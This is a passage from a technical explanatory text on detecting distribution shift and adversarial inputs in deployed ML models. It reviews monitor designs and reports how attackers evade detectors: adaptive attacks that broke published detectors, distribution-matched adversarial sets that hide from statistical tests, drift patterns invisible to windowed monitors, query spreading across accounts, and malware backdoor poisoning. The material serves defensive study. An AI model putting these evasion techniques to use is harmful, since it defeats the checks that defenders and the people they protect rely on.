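The engineers then choose a window, the batch of recent inputs to compare with the reference set. A larger window can reveal a smaller change but takes longer to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, measured this trade-off with aerial photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on one collection and used it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They applied eight tests from two open-source libraries to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

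Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the tests differed a lot. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance rarely did. The main results cover only shifted windows, so a test that gives many false alarms would also do well on them. The study's timings leave out the wait for a window to fill, which is about two minutes for 64 images from a drone that takes one every two seconds.

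Almansour and Tonguz also tried methods that avoid the wait by scoring each image separately. Most took less than a millisecond per image. But they scored a randomly chosen shifted image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reducing each input to a few numbers

Two-sample tests lose much of their power when each input has thousands of values, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Engineers usually reduce each input to far fewer numbers before testing. One method, principal components analysis, finds the combinations of pixel values that vary most from image to image. For CIFAR-10, 32 of these combinations capture about 80% of the variation. Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image into a small set of numbers and rebuild the image from them.

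The deployed model also reduces the dimension of its inputs. A classifier with ten classes already turns every image into ten probabilities, which the monitor can test instead of the image. There is a good theoretical reason to do this under label shift. For example, the share of people whom the disease model flags changes with prevalence, unless the model flags ill and healthy people at the same rate and is therefore useless for diagnosis.

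Any such reduction turns many different inputs into the same few numbers, so the inputs can change while the numbers keep the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they state that they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. An attacker could deliberately look for such a change.

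### Comparing the two sets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the amount of a payment. For every value z, it takes the share of old payments at or below z, F_P(z), and the share of new payments at or below z, F_Q(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

If 60% of old payments but only 40% of new ones are 50 euros or less, and no other cutoff gives a larger difference, then D is 0.2.

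Maximum mean discrepancy compares several numbers at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between points. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

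One test compares a set of old inputs with a set of new ones by adding the average similarity within each set and subtracting twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is about zero. If pairs of old payments have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new payments also 0.6, and mixed pairs 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To check whether chance could produce this value, engineers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the result is at least as large. The test is slow for large sets because it compares every pair. Two sets of 1,000 inputs have about 2 million pairs, and two sets of 10,000 have about 200 million.

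A domain classifier is a second model that learns to tell old inputs from new ones, like the classifier used earlier to estimate importance weights. Engineers train it on half of the data and test it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, its test accuracy should be close to chance. On 1,000 test inputs, half old and half new, an accuracy of about 53% or more is evidence of a shift at the 5% significance level. Engineers can also examine the inputs it most confidently classifies as new to help them understand what has changed.

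Engineers can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probability the deployed model assigns to each class. If they have only the predicted labels, they can use a chi-squared test to compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the bank tests 20 independent features separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the bank would test each feature at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the features are independent. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this strict correction did about as well as joint tests using maximum mean discrepancy.

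Testing every day creates the same problem. Even a single daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the bank would have to divide the level by 365 as well.

### How many inputs a test needs

With n points in the reference set and n in the window, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when

D > 1.36 × √(2/n), which means that n has to exceed 2 × (1.36/D)².

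A gap of 0.2 therefore reaches the threshold with about 92 points in each set. Because the measured gap varies by chance, a test with 92 points per set would detect the shift only slightly more than half the time. Detecting it nine times out of ten takes about 200 points per set.

A stricter limit on false alarms requires surprisingly few extra points. If the bank tests 20 features every day and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the number of points needed rises from 92 to about 315. Halving the gap has a larger effect, quadrupling the number needed.

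These tests therefore work poorly against rare manipulation. In the earlier comparison of drift with an attack, the attacker sent 200 crafted payments a day among about 100,000, or 0.2%. The other 99.8% follow the old distribution, so the crafted payments can create a gap of at most 0.002, whatever they look like. To detect a gap that small, the test needs about 920,000 payments in each set. Filling the window would take more than nine days, during which the attacker would steal over $1.8 million.

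Even that calculation overstates the monitor's ability to detect the attack. If the share of online payments happened to rise by one percentage point over the same nine days, the gap in that feature would be 0.01, five times the largest gap the attack could cause. The bank would get an alarm because of the rise in online payments rather than the attack.

The limit does not apply to every test. If all 200 payments have the same odd combination of merchant and amount, which normally occurs once a day, engineers could detect the attack within hours with a simple count, provided they knew which combination to count.

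### The experiments of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a window. They tested windows of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level and repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data. The alterations included random noise, and rotations, shifts and zooms, all at three strengths. In other experiments, they changed the class frequencies by removing some images of one class. They also made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step gradient attack.

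The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the classifier's ten probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. The table gives the percentage of shifts this method detected, averaged over all kinds of alteration.

| Share of images altered | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 14 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
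| 100% | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The low figures in the first row fit the sample-size calculation. Altering a tenth of the images produces a gap of at most 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 needs about 600 images to reach the threshold when the monitor corrects for ten tests. The rates stay below 100% even for the largest windows because some alterations were very slight. The monitor detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time with 10,000 images.

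With windows of 1,000 images, tests on the class probabilities detected 70% of all shifts. The best version of maximum mean discrepancy detected 61%, tests on the raw pixels 54%, the domain classifier 51%, and the chi-squared test on predicted labels 46%. The domain classifier did especially badly with few images. With windows of 100, it detected 21% of shifts, compared with 47% for tests on the class probabilities, probably because it uses half of the data for training.

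For the adversarial examples, the tests on class probabilities had a detection rate of 43% with 100 images and 83% with 1,000. Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images had rates of 27% and 40%. The class probabilities may work better here because a gradient attack is designed to change those outputs.

These rates are weak evidence that a drift monitor also protects against attacks, because the experiment made detection easy in two ways. At least a tenth of the images were adversarial, 50 times the share in the bank example. The attack was also designed only to fool the classifier, with no attempt to evade detection by the monitor.

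### A large shift can be harmless

Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The monitor correctly detected the shift, and again the classifier lost no accuracy.

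To distinguish such cases from harmful shift, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling only the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. But the check can exaggerate the damage. When the lender in the earlier example attracted more freelancers, the applicants who looked most clearly new would have been self-employed. The check would have found an accuracy of 60%, although accuracy across all applicants was still 77.5%.

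Guan and Zhou describe two large shifts that had different effects. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies small images of tissue as tumour or normal, on slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner supplied the reference set. The other two each had a different scanner. The model had not been trained on any of these slides, and the researchers left it unchanged.

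Raw measures of shift have no natural unit, so the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from the reference set and measured how far each differed from the whole set. They used the average difference, which represents ordinary variation, as the unit. They then measured 20 batches from each of the other two hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance in the table measures how far the images lie from the reference average, adjusted for how much the reference images vary in each direction.

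| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | about 25 times ordinary variation | about 25 times ordinary variation |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in ROC-AUC (ranking of tumour above normal images) | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The fourth and fifth hospitals would both have set off an alarm, but the model got worse only at the fourth. The fifth hospital's inputs had shifted about twice as far as the fourth's by Mahalanobis distance, yet the model did slightly better there than on the reference set.

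Measuring the inputs more accurately would not solve this problem on its own, because the damage also depends on the model. For example, the tumour classifiers of Miller and colleagues did equally well on images from familiar hospitals, but their performance on images from a new hospital varied widely from one classifier to another, although the images had shifted by the same amount for all of them.

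Guan and Zhou therefore recommend monitoring the model's confidence as well. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image i, their index is

2 × the average of |pᵢ − 0.5|,

which is 0 if the model is completely undecided about every image and 1 if it is always certain. The index needs no labels, and it fell at the hospital where the model got worse and rose at the other.

This is encouraging, but the 40 batches come from only two hospitals, so they amount to two tests of the index. Confidence can also stay high while a model fails, as it did for the X-ray model that relied on a printed marker. The share of images showing tumours was also half in every batch. If tumours became rarer and the model was more confident about normal tissue, the index would rise even if the model's answers had not improved.

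### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models that all fit the training data well is a second sign of trouble that can be detected without labels. Such models mostly agree on familiar inputs but are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated images, because the training data are compatible with several answers.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M. The last layer of their network has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single fixed output, so engineers can draw many slightly different sets of predictions for a batch of inputs with little computation. They calculate the share of inputs on which each set differs from the model's main predictions and record the highest share. They first do this for many held-out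 batches from normal conditions. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch has a higher figure than, say, 90% of the normal batches. It needs neither new labels nor the training data.

When accuracy was known to have fallen, D3M with batches of 50 inputs detected 69% of the failures on heart-disease records, 74% on the newer version of CIFAR-10, and 99% on tumour slides. Tests on the model's class probabilities, the method that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, detected 46%, 12% and 87% on the same three datasets. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did about as well as D3M, at 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data and has to train more models while the system is in use.

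D3M's results were erratic for small batches. On the heart records, it detected 38% of failures with 10 patients and only 25% with 20, with standard deviations between runs of 19 and 28 percentage points respectively. Its results on hospital records were more reassuring. The researchers trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and tested it on later half-years. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M gave few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and used it on increasingly older groups, the model's performance fell clearly and D3M detected the failure.

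The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version with two classes and assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. In that case, a fall in accuracy implies more disagreement, because the correct rule is itself a model that fits the old data, and it disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old.

The proof of the converse, that more disagreement implies a fall in accuracy, relies on a condition that no actual shift can meet. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the models' error on the old data and κ is the most by which the frequency of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement is itself such an event, so it can rise by at most κ. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shift is therefore mainly experimental.

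### How often monitors ignore harmless shift

A larger comparison suggests that most monitors are bad at ignoring harmless shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing methods and a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones.

CALD is designed for models such as TabPFN, the network pre-trained on synthetic tables, and the similar TabICL. For each incoming batch, it briefly retrains the model's final layers to keep giving the right answers on a small set of old, labelled cases while reversing the model's original answers on the new batch. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new inputs are very different, the model can change its answers on them without affecting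 the old cases, so this loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low compared with batches from normal conditions. It then discards the retrained layers.

The table averages the published rates over the seven datasets of each kind. Each method was set to raise a false alarm on 5% of batches with no shift.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shift | Silence on harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
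| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| All class probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

Maximum mean discrepancy detected nearly every harmful shift, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. CALD with TabICL had the best combination of rates in the table. Its narrow lead over the highest class probability, one of the simplest methods, depends on a single income dataset, where the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points. The simple method raised a false alarm every time on that dataset, while CALD never did. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD avoided a false alarm 50% of the time on average, and the simple method 52%.

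The work on CALD also explains why a monitor that uses only inputs can't separate the two kinds of shift perfectly. If the right answers stay the same, the error rate changes only when the inputs the model gets wrong become more or less common. Without labels, the monitor can't identify those inputs, so it responds to a change in how common any inputs are.

CALD does come with a guarantee about false alarms. With a level of α and K normal batches for comparison, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most

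α + 1/(K + 1).

With α = 5% and the 50 normal batches used in the experiments, this is about 7%. The guarantee holds only if engineers fix all settings in advance. It does not cover the main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate for those using data they knew had shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate performed about as well on average.

None of these guarantees covers concept shift, which can leave the inputs unchanged, as with the reversed tax rule. If the inputs stay the same, the disagreement between models does too. The CALD paper also excludes pure label shift, adversarial inputs and engineering errors.

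### Monitoring with a few labels

A small number of labels removes the need to assume that the right answers have stayed the same. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* calculates an upper limit U₀ on the model's normal risk and a lower limit Lₜ on its average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm once

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the tolerated increase. The limits allow for repeated checking. If the risk never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if engineers look at the result every minute for years.

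This method uses only labelled inputs, so it can be slow when labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues extend it by having a second model guess the labels of the remaining inputs. The guesses may be wrong, so they correct the result with the inputs whose true labels they know:

estimated risk = loss on unlabelled inputs, using guessed labels
+ (loss using true labels − loss using guessed labels) on labelled inputs.

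Suppose the fraud classifier disagrees with the guessed labels on 8% of unlabelled payments. On 100 payments with known labels, it disagrees with the guessed labels on 9 and with the known labels on 6. The guesses therefore overstate its error rate by about 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the second model is. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the weight of its guesses according to how useful they have recently been.

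The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step. In the first experiment, images became gradually noisier until the risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The new method gave an alarm at about step 760, and the one using only labelled inputs at about step 800. A method that used no labels gave no alarm. In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The two methods that used labels gave alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

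The guessed labels cut the delay by 30 to 40 steps, a useful but small part of the total. Zhang and colleagues also accepted up to a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make both methods slower. Better guesses helped somewhat. For the language model, the alarm came at about step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model guessed the labels, and at about step 450 when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did.

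The guarantee holds for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because the true labels come from current data. But it requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of what the model currently receives. A bank's investigators check the payments that look most suspicious, so the bank would also have to check some payments at random. A week's delay in getting the labels would delay the alarm by a week.

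Random checks are also a poor way to find rare manipulation. The 200 crafted payments a day raise the classifier's error rate by 0.2 percentage points, within the tolerance of 2 points. The damage would look much larger relative to normal losses if it were measured in money, but the sample would still have to include some of the crafted payments. If they make up 0.2% of the total, a random sample of 100 payments contains none of them 82% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 contains about two.

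## Detecting inputs made to mislead

A monitor that compares whole windows of data can miss 200 crafted payments among 100,000. The bank can instead examine each payment, or each customer's series of payments, for signs of manipulation. But an attacker who learns of these checks can craft payments that pass them.

Against a classifier alone, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that causes the highest loss. Suppose the engineers add a detector that gives each input a suspicion score s(x) and rejects every input with a score above a threshold τ. The attacker's problem is then to

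maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S for which s(x + δ) ≤ τ.

A detector blocks some of the inputs that an attacker could use to fool the classifier. These may be exactly the inputs that existing attacks tend to find, while others that fool the classifier just as well go undetected. In that case, the detector will do very well in tests against existing attacks but give almost no protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that also evade the detector.

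### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Even an attacker who doesn't try to hide can be hard to find among ordinary users. Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated inputs, gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones, and 1 input in 10,000 is manipulated. Among a million inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and gives false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

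In general, if a share π of inputs is manipulated, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is u, the share of alarms that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)u).

Catching every manipulated input would raise this share only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

The bank in the earlier example is better off, because 0.2% of its payments are crafted. The same detector would give 190 correct alarms and 998 false ones a day, so 16% of its alarms would be correct. If investigators had time to check 100 of those alarms, they would find about 16 of the 200 thefts.

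Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that researchers report at least the share of adversarial examples that a detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even that rate is too high for a system in which only 1 in 10,000 inputs is manipulated.

### Scores for single inputs

Many detectors measure how unusual an input is for the class that the model assigns to it. If a network calls an image a cat, its internal features should resemble those of other cats. One method uses the output h(x) of the network's last hidden layer and calculates

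density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(z)‖² / σ²),

where the average is over training examples z of the predicted class and σ sets the scale. The detector rejects inputs with a low density.

Two detectors that Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* apply similar ideas to malware. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each program's features, and trains it to keep malicious and harmless programs apart. If d is a program's distance from the centre of a class and m is the median distance for training examples of that class, its score for the class is

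|d − m| / (b × m),

where b is a constant. With b = 1 and m = 2, a program at distance 10 scores 4. CADE then takes the lower of the program's scores for the two classes. Malware can therefore pass as ordinary by moving close to the typical harmless program, however little it resembles other malware.

The other detector, Transcendent, calculates the share of training examples in a class that fit the class no better than the new program does. If 30 of 1,000 harmless programs fit as badly or worse, the share is 3%. Transcendent multiplies the share for the predicted class by one minus the share for the other class, and treats a low product as a sign of drift.

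### Disagreement between models

The D3M monitor measures disagreement between models over whole batches, but disagreement can also mark a single input as suspicious. The models can be copies of one network with different parts switched off at random (dropout). Nearly every copy should give the same answer for an ordinary image, while an adversarial example that barely crosses one copy's decision boundary may not fool the others.

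The earlier linear model, with 10,000 inputs, weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a starting score of 2.5, shows how much protection this can give. An attacker can bring its score down to zero by changing every input by 0.025 in the right direction. Suppose the engineers add a second model with the same starting score and weights of the same size, but with signs unrelated to the first model's. The two models' weights then have the same sign on about 5,000 inputs. Changing any other input lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount, so to bring both scores to zero, the attacker has to change the 5,000 shared inputs by 0.05 each. That is twice the change per input needed against the first model alone, but it may still be too small to see.

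### Patterns across one user's queries

When an attacker probes a model by trial and error, each input may look normal, but the series can reveal the attack. For example, someone looking for the largest payment the model will accept might try 400, 200, 300, 250 and 275 euros at the same shop. A monitor can detect such probing by storing each user's recent inputs and counting how many are close copies of one another, or by adding up weak signs of manipulation over many inputs.

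Counting flags across many of a user's inputs can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 10% of an attacker's inputs and 1% of an honest user's, and a monitor raises an alarm when at least 6 of a user's last 100 inputs have been flagged. If the flags are independent, the monitor raises an alarm for 94% of attackers and about 0.05% of honest users. With one attacker among 10,000 users, about 15% of its alarms are correct. A real monitor would probably do worse, because an honest user's flags tend to cluster, for instance during a holiday abroad.

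The attacker can also spread his inputs out, for example by sending a hundred queries from 50 accounts, with only two from each. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, simulated attackers who mixed their probes with other traffic, so that probes made up only 5% of the inputs during the probing phase. The model's accuracy hardly changed until the main attack began. They note that attackers facing a more sensitive monitor can learn to use an even smaller share of probes.

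Some attackers send few probes or none. A card thief, for example, has too few cards for a long search. The attackers in the study by Yang and colleagues prepared their changes on their own substitute models, so there was no series of queries for a monitor to detect.

### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its training method but did not have the trained detector. They used a stronger attack than many of the original papers had, one that searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer.

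The table gives results for four of the detectors on handwritten digits. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of length 2.05.

| Detector | Attacks stopped, attacker unaware | Average change needed, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between random copies | 75% | 3.68 |
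| Blurring the image first | 80% | No increase |

An attacker who knew about either of the first two detectors succeeded every time, with a change only about 10% larger than before. Both detectors are neural networks, so the attacker can use gradients against them as well as against the classifier.

On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, several detectors failed even against attacks not designed to evade them. The detectors in the first two rows could catch 70% of the attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images. The density score did no better, because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. On digits, the density score forced an informed attacker to make changes of length 3.81, which people begin to notice.

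One method detected adversarial digits by their last principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary least, where they differed from ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the images, which is almost always completely black in ordinary digits but contained faint traces of the attack in adversarial ones. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference was also peculiar to the digit collection and disappeared in CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

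Maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample test that compares average similarities, also failed. It could not distinguish a set of 100 adversarial digits from ordinary ones, or even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary ones. Rabanser and colleagues had some success with the same test, but they used it against the one-step gradient attack, which does not minimize the change to the input.

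The detector that measures disagreement between random copies of a model was the hardest to evade. The first attack designed against it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why their search had stalled and aimed it at many random copies at once, and 98% of the new attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked. On CIFAR-10, the detector meant that attackers had to change images five times as much, but people still could not see the change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack later broke feature squeezing, a method that compares a model's answers on an image and on simplified versions of it.

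### What a robust detector would imply

A detector can reject an altered image without working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this gives detection only a limited advantage over classification when the attacker can move an input no more than a fixed distance.

A classifier is robust at distance e on an image x if it gives the right answer for every input within e of x. A detector here means a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance e on x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every other input within e of x. Requiring it to classify x correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything.

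Tramèr turns any detector that is robust at distance e into a classifier that is robust at distance e/2. The classifier first runs the detector on its input x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches for any input z within e/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for z.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to reach x′. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within e/2 of x′. Any input z that the search finds is also within e/2 of x′, so it is within e of x. The detector gives the right answer for every input it accepts within that distance, so its answer for z is right. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct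 about half as many.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at e/2 into a detector that is robust at e. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier's answer changes somewhere within e/2 of it. It will also reject ordinary images on which the classifier isn't robust.

Neither construction needs more training data, so the two tasks are equally hard in terms of data, apart from the factor of two in distance. But the search for z can take impractically long when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore leaves open whether engineers could build a fast, robust detector without being able to build an equally robust classifier that is also fast. Tramèr would be surprised if they could, because the available evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100%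 accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new attacked images. He acknowledges that this evidence does not settle the question.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One paper's figures implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks at distance 2.9. If those figures were right, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector supposedly worked on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, and most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

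Results for certified defences, whose accuracy figures are mathematically guaranteed, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector achieved 37% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a certified classifier achieved 39% when the limit was 4 levels.

The proof works only if distance is measured so that two changes of size e/2 never add up to a change larger than e. The usual measure of a patch's size does not have this property, so the theorem does not cover attacks that use printed signs or stickers.

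Tramèr's standard for robustness is also higher than some defenders need. A detector that catches 95% of attempts on every kind of payment is not robust by that standard if the attacker can find the other 5%. But a thief who can't predict which attempts will pass needs 20 attempts on average for each success, and the fraud may not be worthwhile if he loses a card every time the detector catches him.

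### Adversarial examples matched to natural data

A test on many inputs at once uses more evidence than a score for one input. To find out whether such tests can also fail, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) created sets of adversarial images whose features at every layer of the network had nearly the same distribution as those of ordinary images (*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*).

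They tested these images against a version of maximum mean discrepancy that compares a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. This test had detected standard adversarial examples every time with 50 images or fewer. The matched examples fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10 in 97% of cases, and the test detected them only 6% of the time with 300 images, about as often as it raises false alarms. Detection rose to 78% with 1,000 images, plus another 1,000 for tuning the test. Few defenders will have 2,000 known examples of an attack, and the test assumes that every image in the suspicious set is adversarial.

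Detectors that score single images also did worse on matched examples. When four of them were set to catch 95% of adversarial examples, their false-alarm rates were between 34% and 83% for a standard attack and between 88% and 95% for matched examples. Random guessing would give 95%. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 34% would be of little use where manipulation is rare, because if one input in 10,000 were manipulated, only about 0.03% of its alarms would be right.

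These attackers knew the model they were attacking. When Kaya and colleagues instead prepared matched examples on one CIFAR-10 network and used them against another, only 24% to 46% succeeded. Tests on the most revealing layer of the second network detected 84% to 99% of sets of 100 images. Keeping a model secret therefore made attacks less likely to succeed and easier to detect, although it would not help against an attacker who obtained a copy.

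Adversarial training also helped. Changes of the same size succeeded against an adversarially trained network in 42% of cases, and the test detected 37% of sets of 300 images. When the attacker could make changes more than twice as large, 82% succeeded and the detection rate rose to 46%.

The same method can hide an ordinary shift from a monitor. In one experiment, a drift detector always detected a change from photographs of Boeing 737s to photographs of Boeing 747s, using 100 images of each. After the researchers slightly altered the 747 images, it never detected the change, even with 300. Altering photographs that had artificial snow added to them had the same effect. In both cases the researchers altered all the new images, which a real attacker could do only by controlling the whole feed.

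### Drift that a monitor cannot see

Drift can also escape detection because of its timing. Many monitors compare two windows of data, so they miss any change that leaves the average mix the same in both. For example, a monitor that compares this week with last week misses a pattern that changes from day to day but repeats every week. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out which patterns remain hidden for each common choice of windows. These patterns depend only on which data the monitor compares, so a better statistical test does not help.

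A monitor with a fixed reference set misses a repeating pattern if the pattern's average matches the reference. A monitor whose reference set keeps growing can miss any change within the first reference period if later data settle at that period's average.

Hinder and colleagues confirmed this with simulated streams of 1,000 data points. For streams that a monitor should miss according to the theory, the smallest p-value in the stream was usually between about 0.2 and 0.65, so a test at the 5% level would not have raised an alarm. Monitors with other windows often detected the same streams with p-values near zero. Combining monitors with different windows therefore misses fewer patterns. Monitors that test for any change within a single window don't have this weakness.

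Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose half of all payments are large, half are foreign, and the two are unrelated. If all large payments are later foreign and all small ones domestic, half are still large and half are still foreign, so Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two features would not detect the change.

An attacker would need to control much of the data at each moment to exploit these gaps, and Hinder and colleagues warn that hidden patterns may be numerically unstable. Engineers can also use the theory to hide harmless changes from a monitor. In data from a water network, a monitor with one-day windows reacted to weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mainly detected the leak the engineers were looking for.

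### A classifier and a drift detector together

If a classifier and a drift detector have different weaknesses, an attacker might find it hard to get past both. Yang and colleagues tested this on Windows programs and Android apps. The classifier labels each new program, and analysts inspect the 500 that the drift detector ranks as most unusual out of a month's 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeds only if the classifier calls the malware harmless and the detector leaves it out of the 500.

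The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and uses it to build substitute models. He then works out a single change to apply to all his malware. He may add features, such as unused space in a file, but not remove any, because removing features could stop the malware from working.

Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows programs, the success rate rose from about 78% to between 96% and 100% as the attacker's limit increased from a quarter of each changeable feature's range to the full range. On Android apps, it rose from about 72% with 50 added features to between 95% and 99% with 500.

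When CADE ran alongside the classifier, making an already large change even larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. The extreme values fooled the classifier but were unlike anything in the training data, so CADE placed the malware far from the typical harmless program and ranked it as unusual.

Transcendent did not give the same protection, even when it used the same kind of autoencoder. It measures how far a program lies from the boundary between malicious and harmless. Malware changed enough to land deep in the harmless side is far from that boundary, so Transcendent can treat it as a safe case. When Transcendent used the classifier's own internal features instead of the autoencoder's, attacks on Windows programs succeeded much more often. Adding a drift detector therefore helped only in some settings, and the benefit depended on how the detector defined "unusual".

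Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast for backdoors. Their attacker submitted harmless programs containing a trigger, and the defenders correctly labelled them as harmless and used them for retraining. Against the classifier alone, the attack on Windows programs succeeded at least 87% of the time with 100 poisoned programs and at least 91% with 1,000. With CADE in place, adding more poisoned programs could lower the overall success rate. The autoencoder had to learn to tell them apart, and when no room was left near the typical harmless program, it moved those with the trigger further away.

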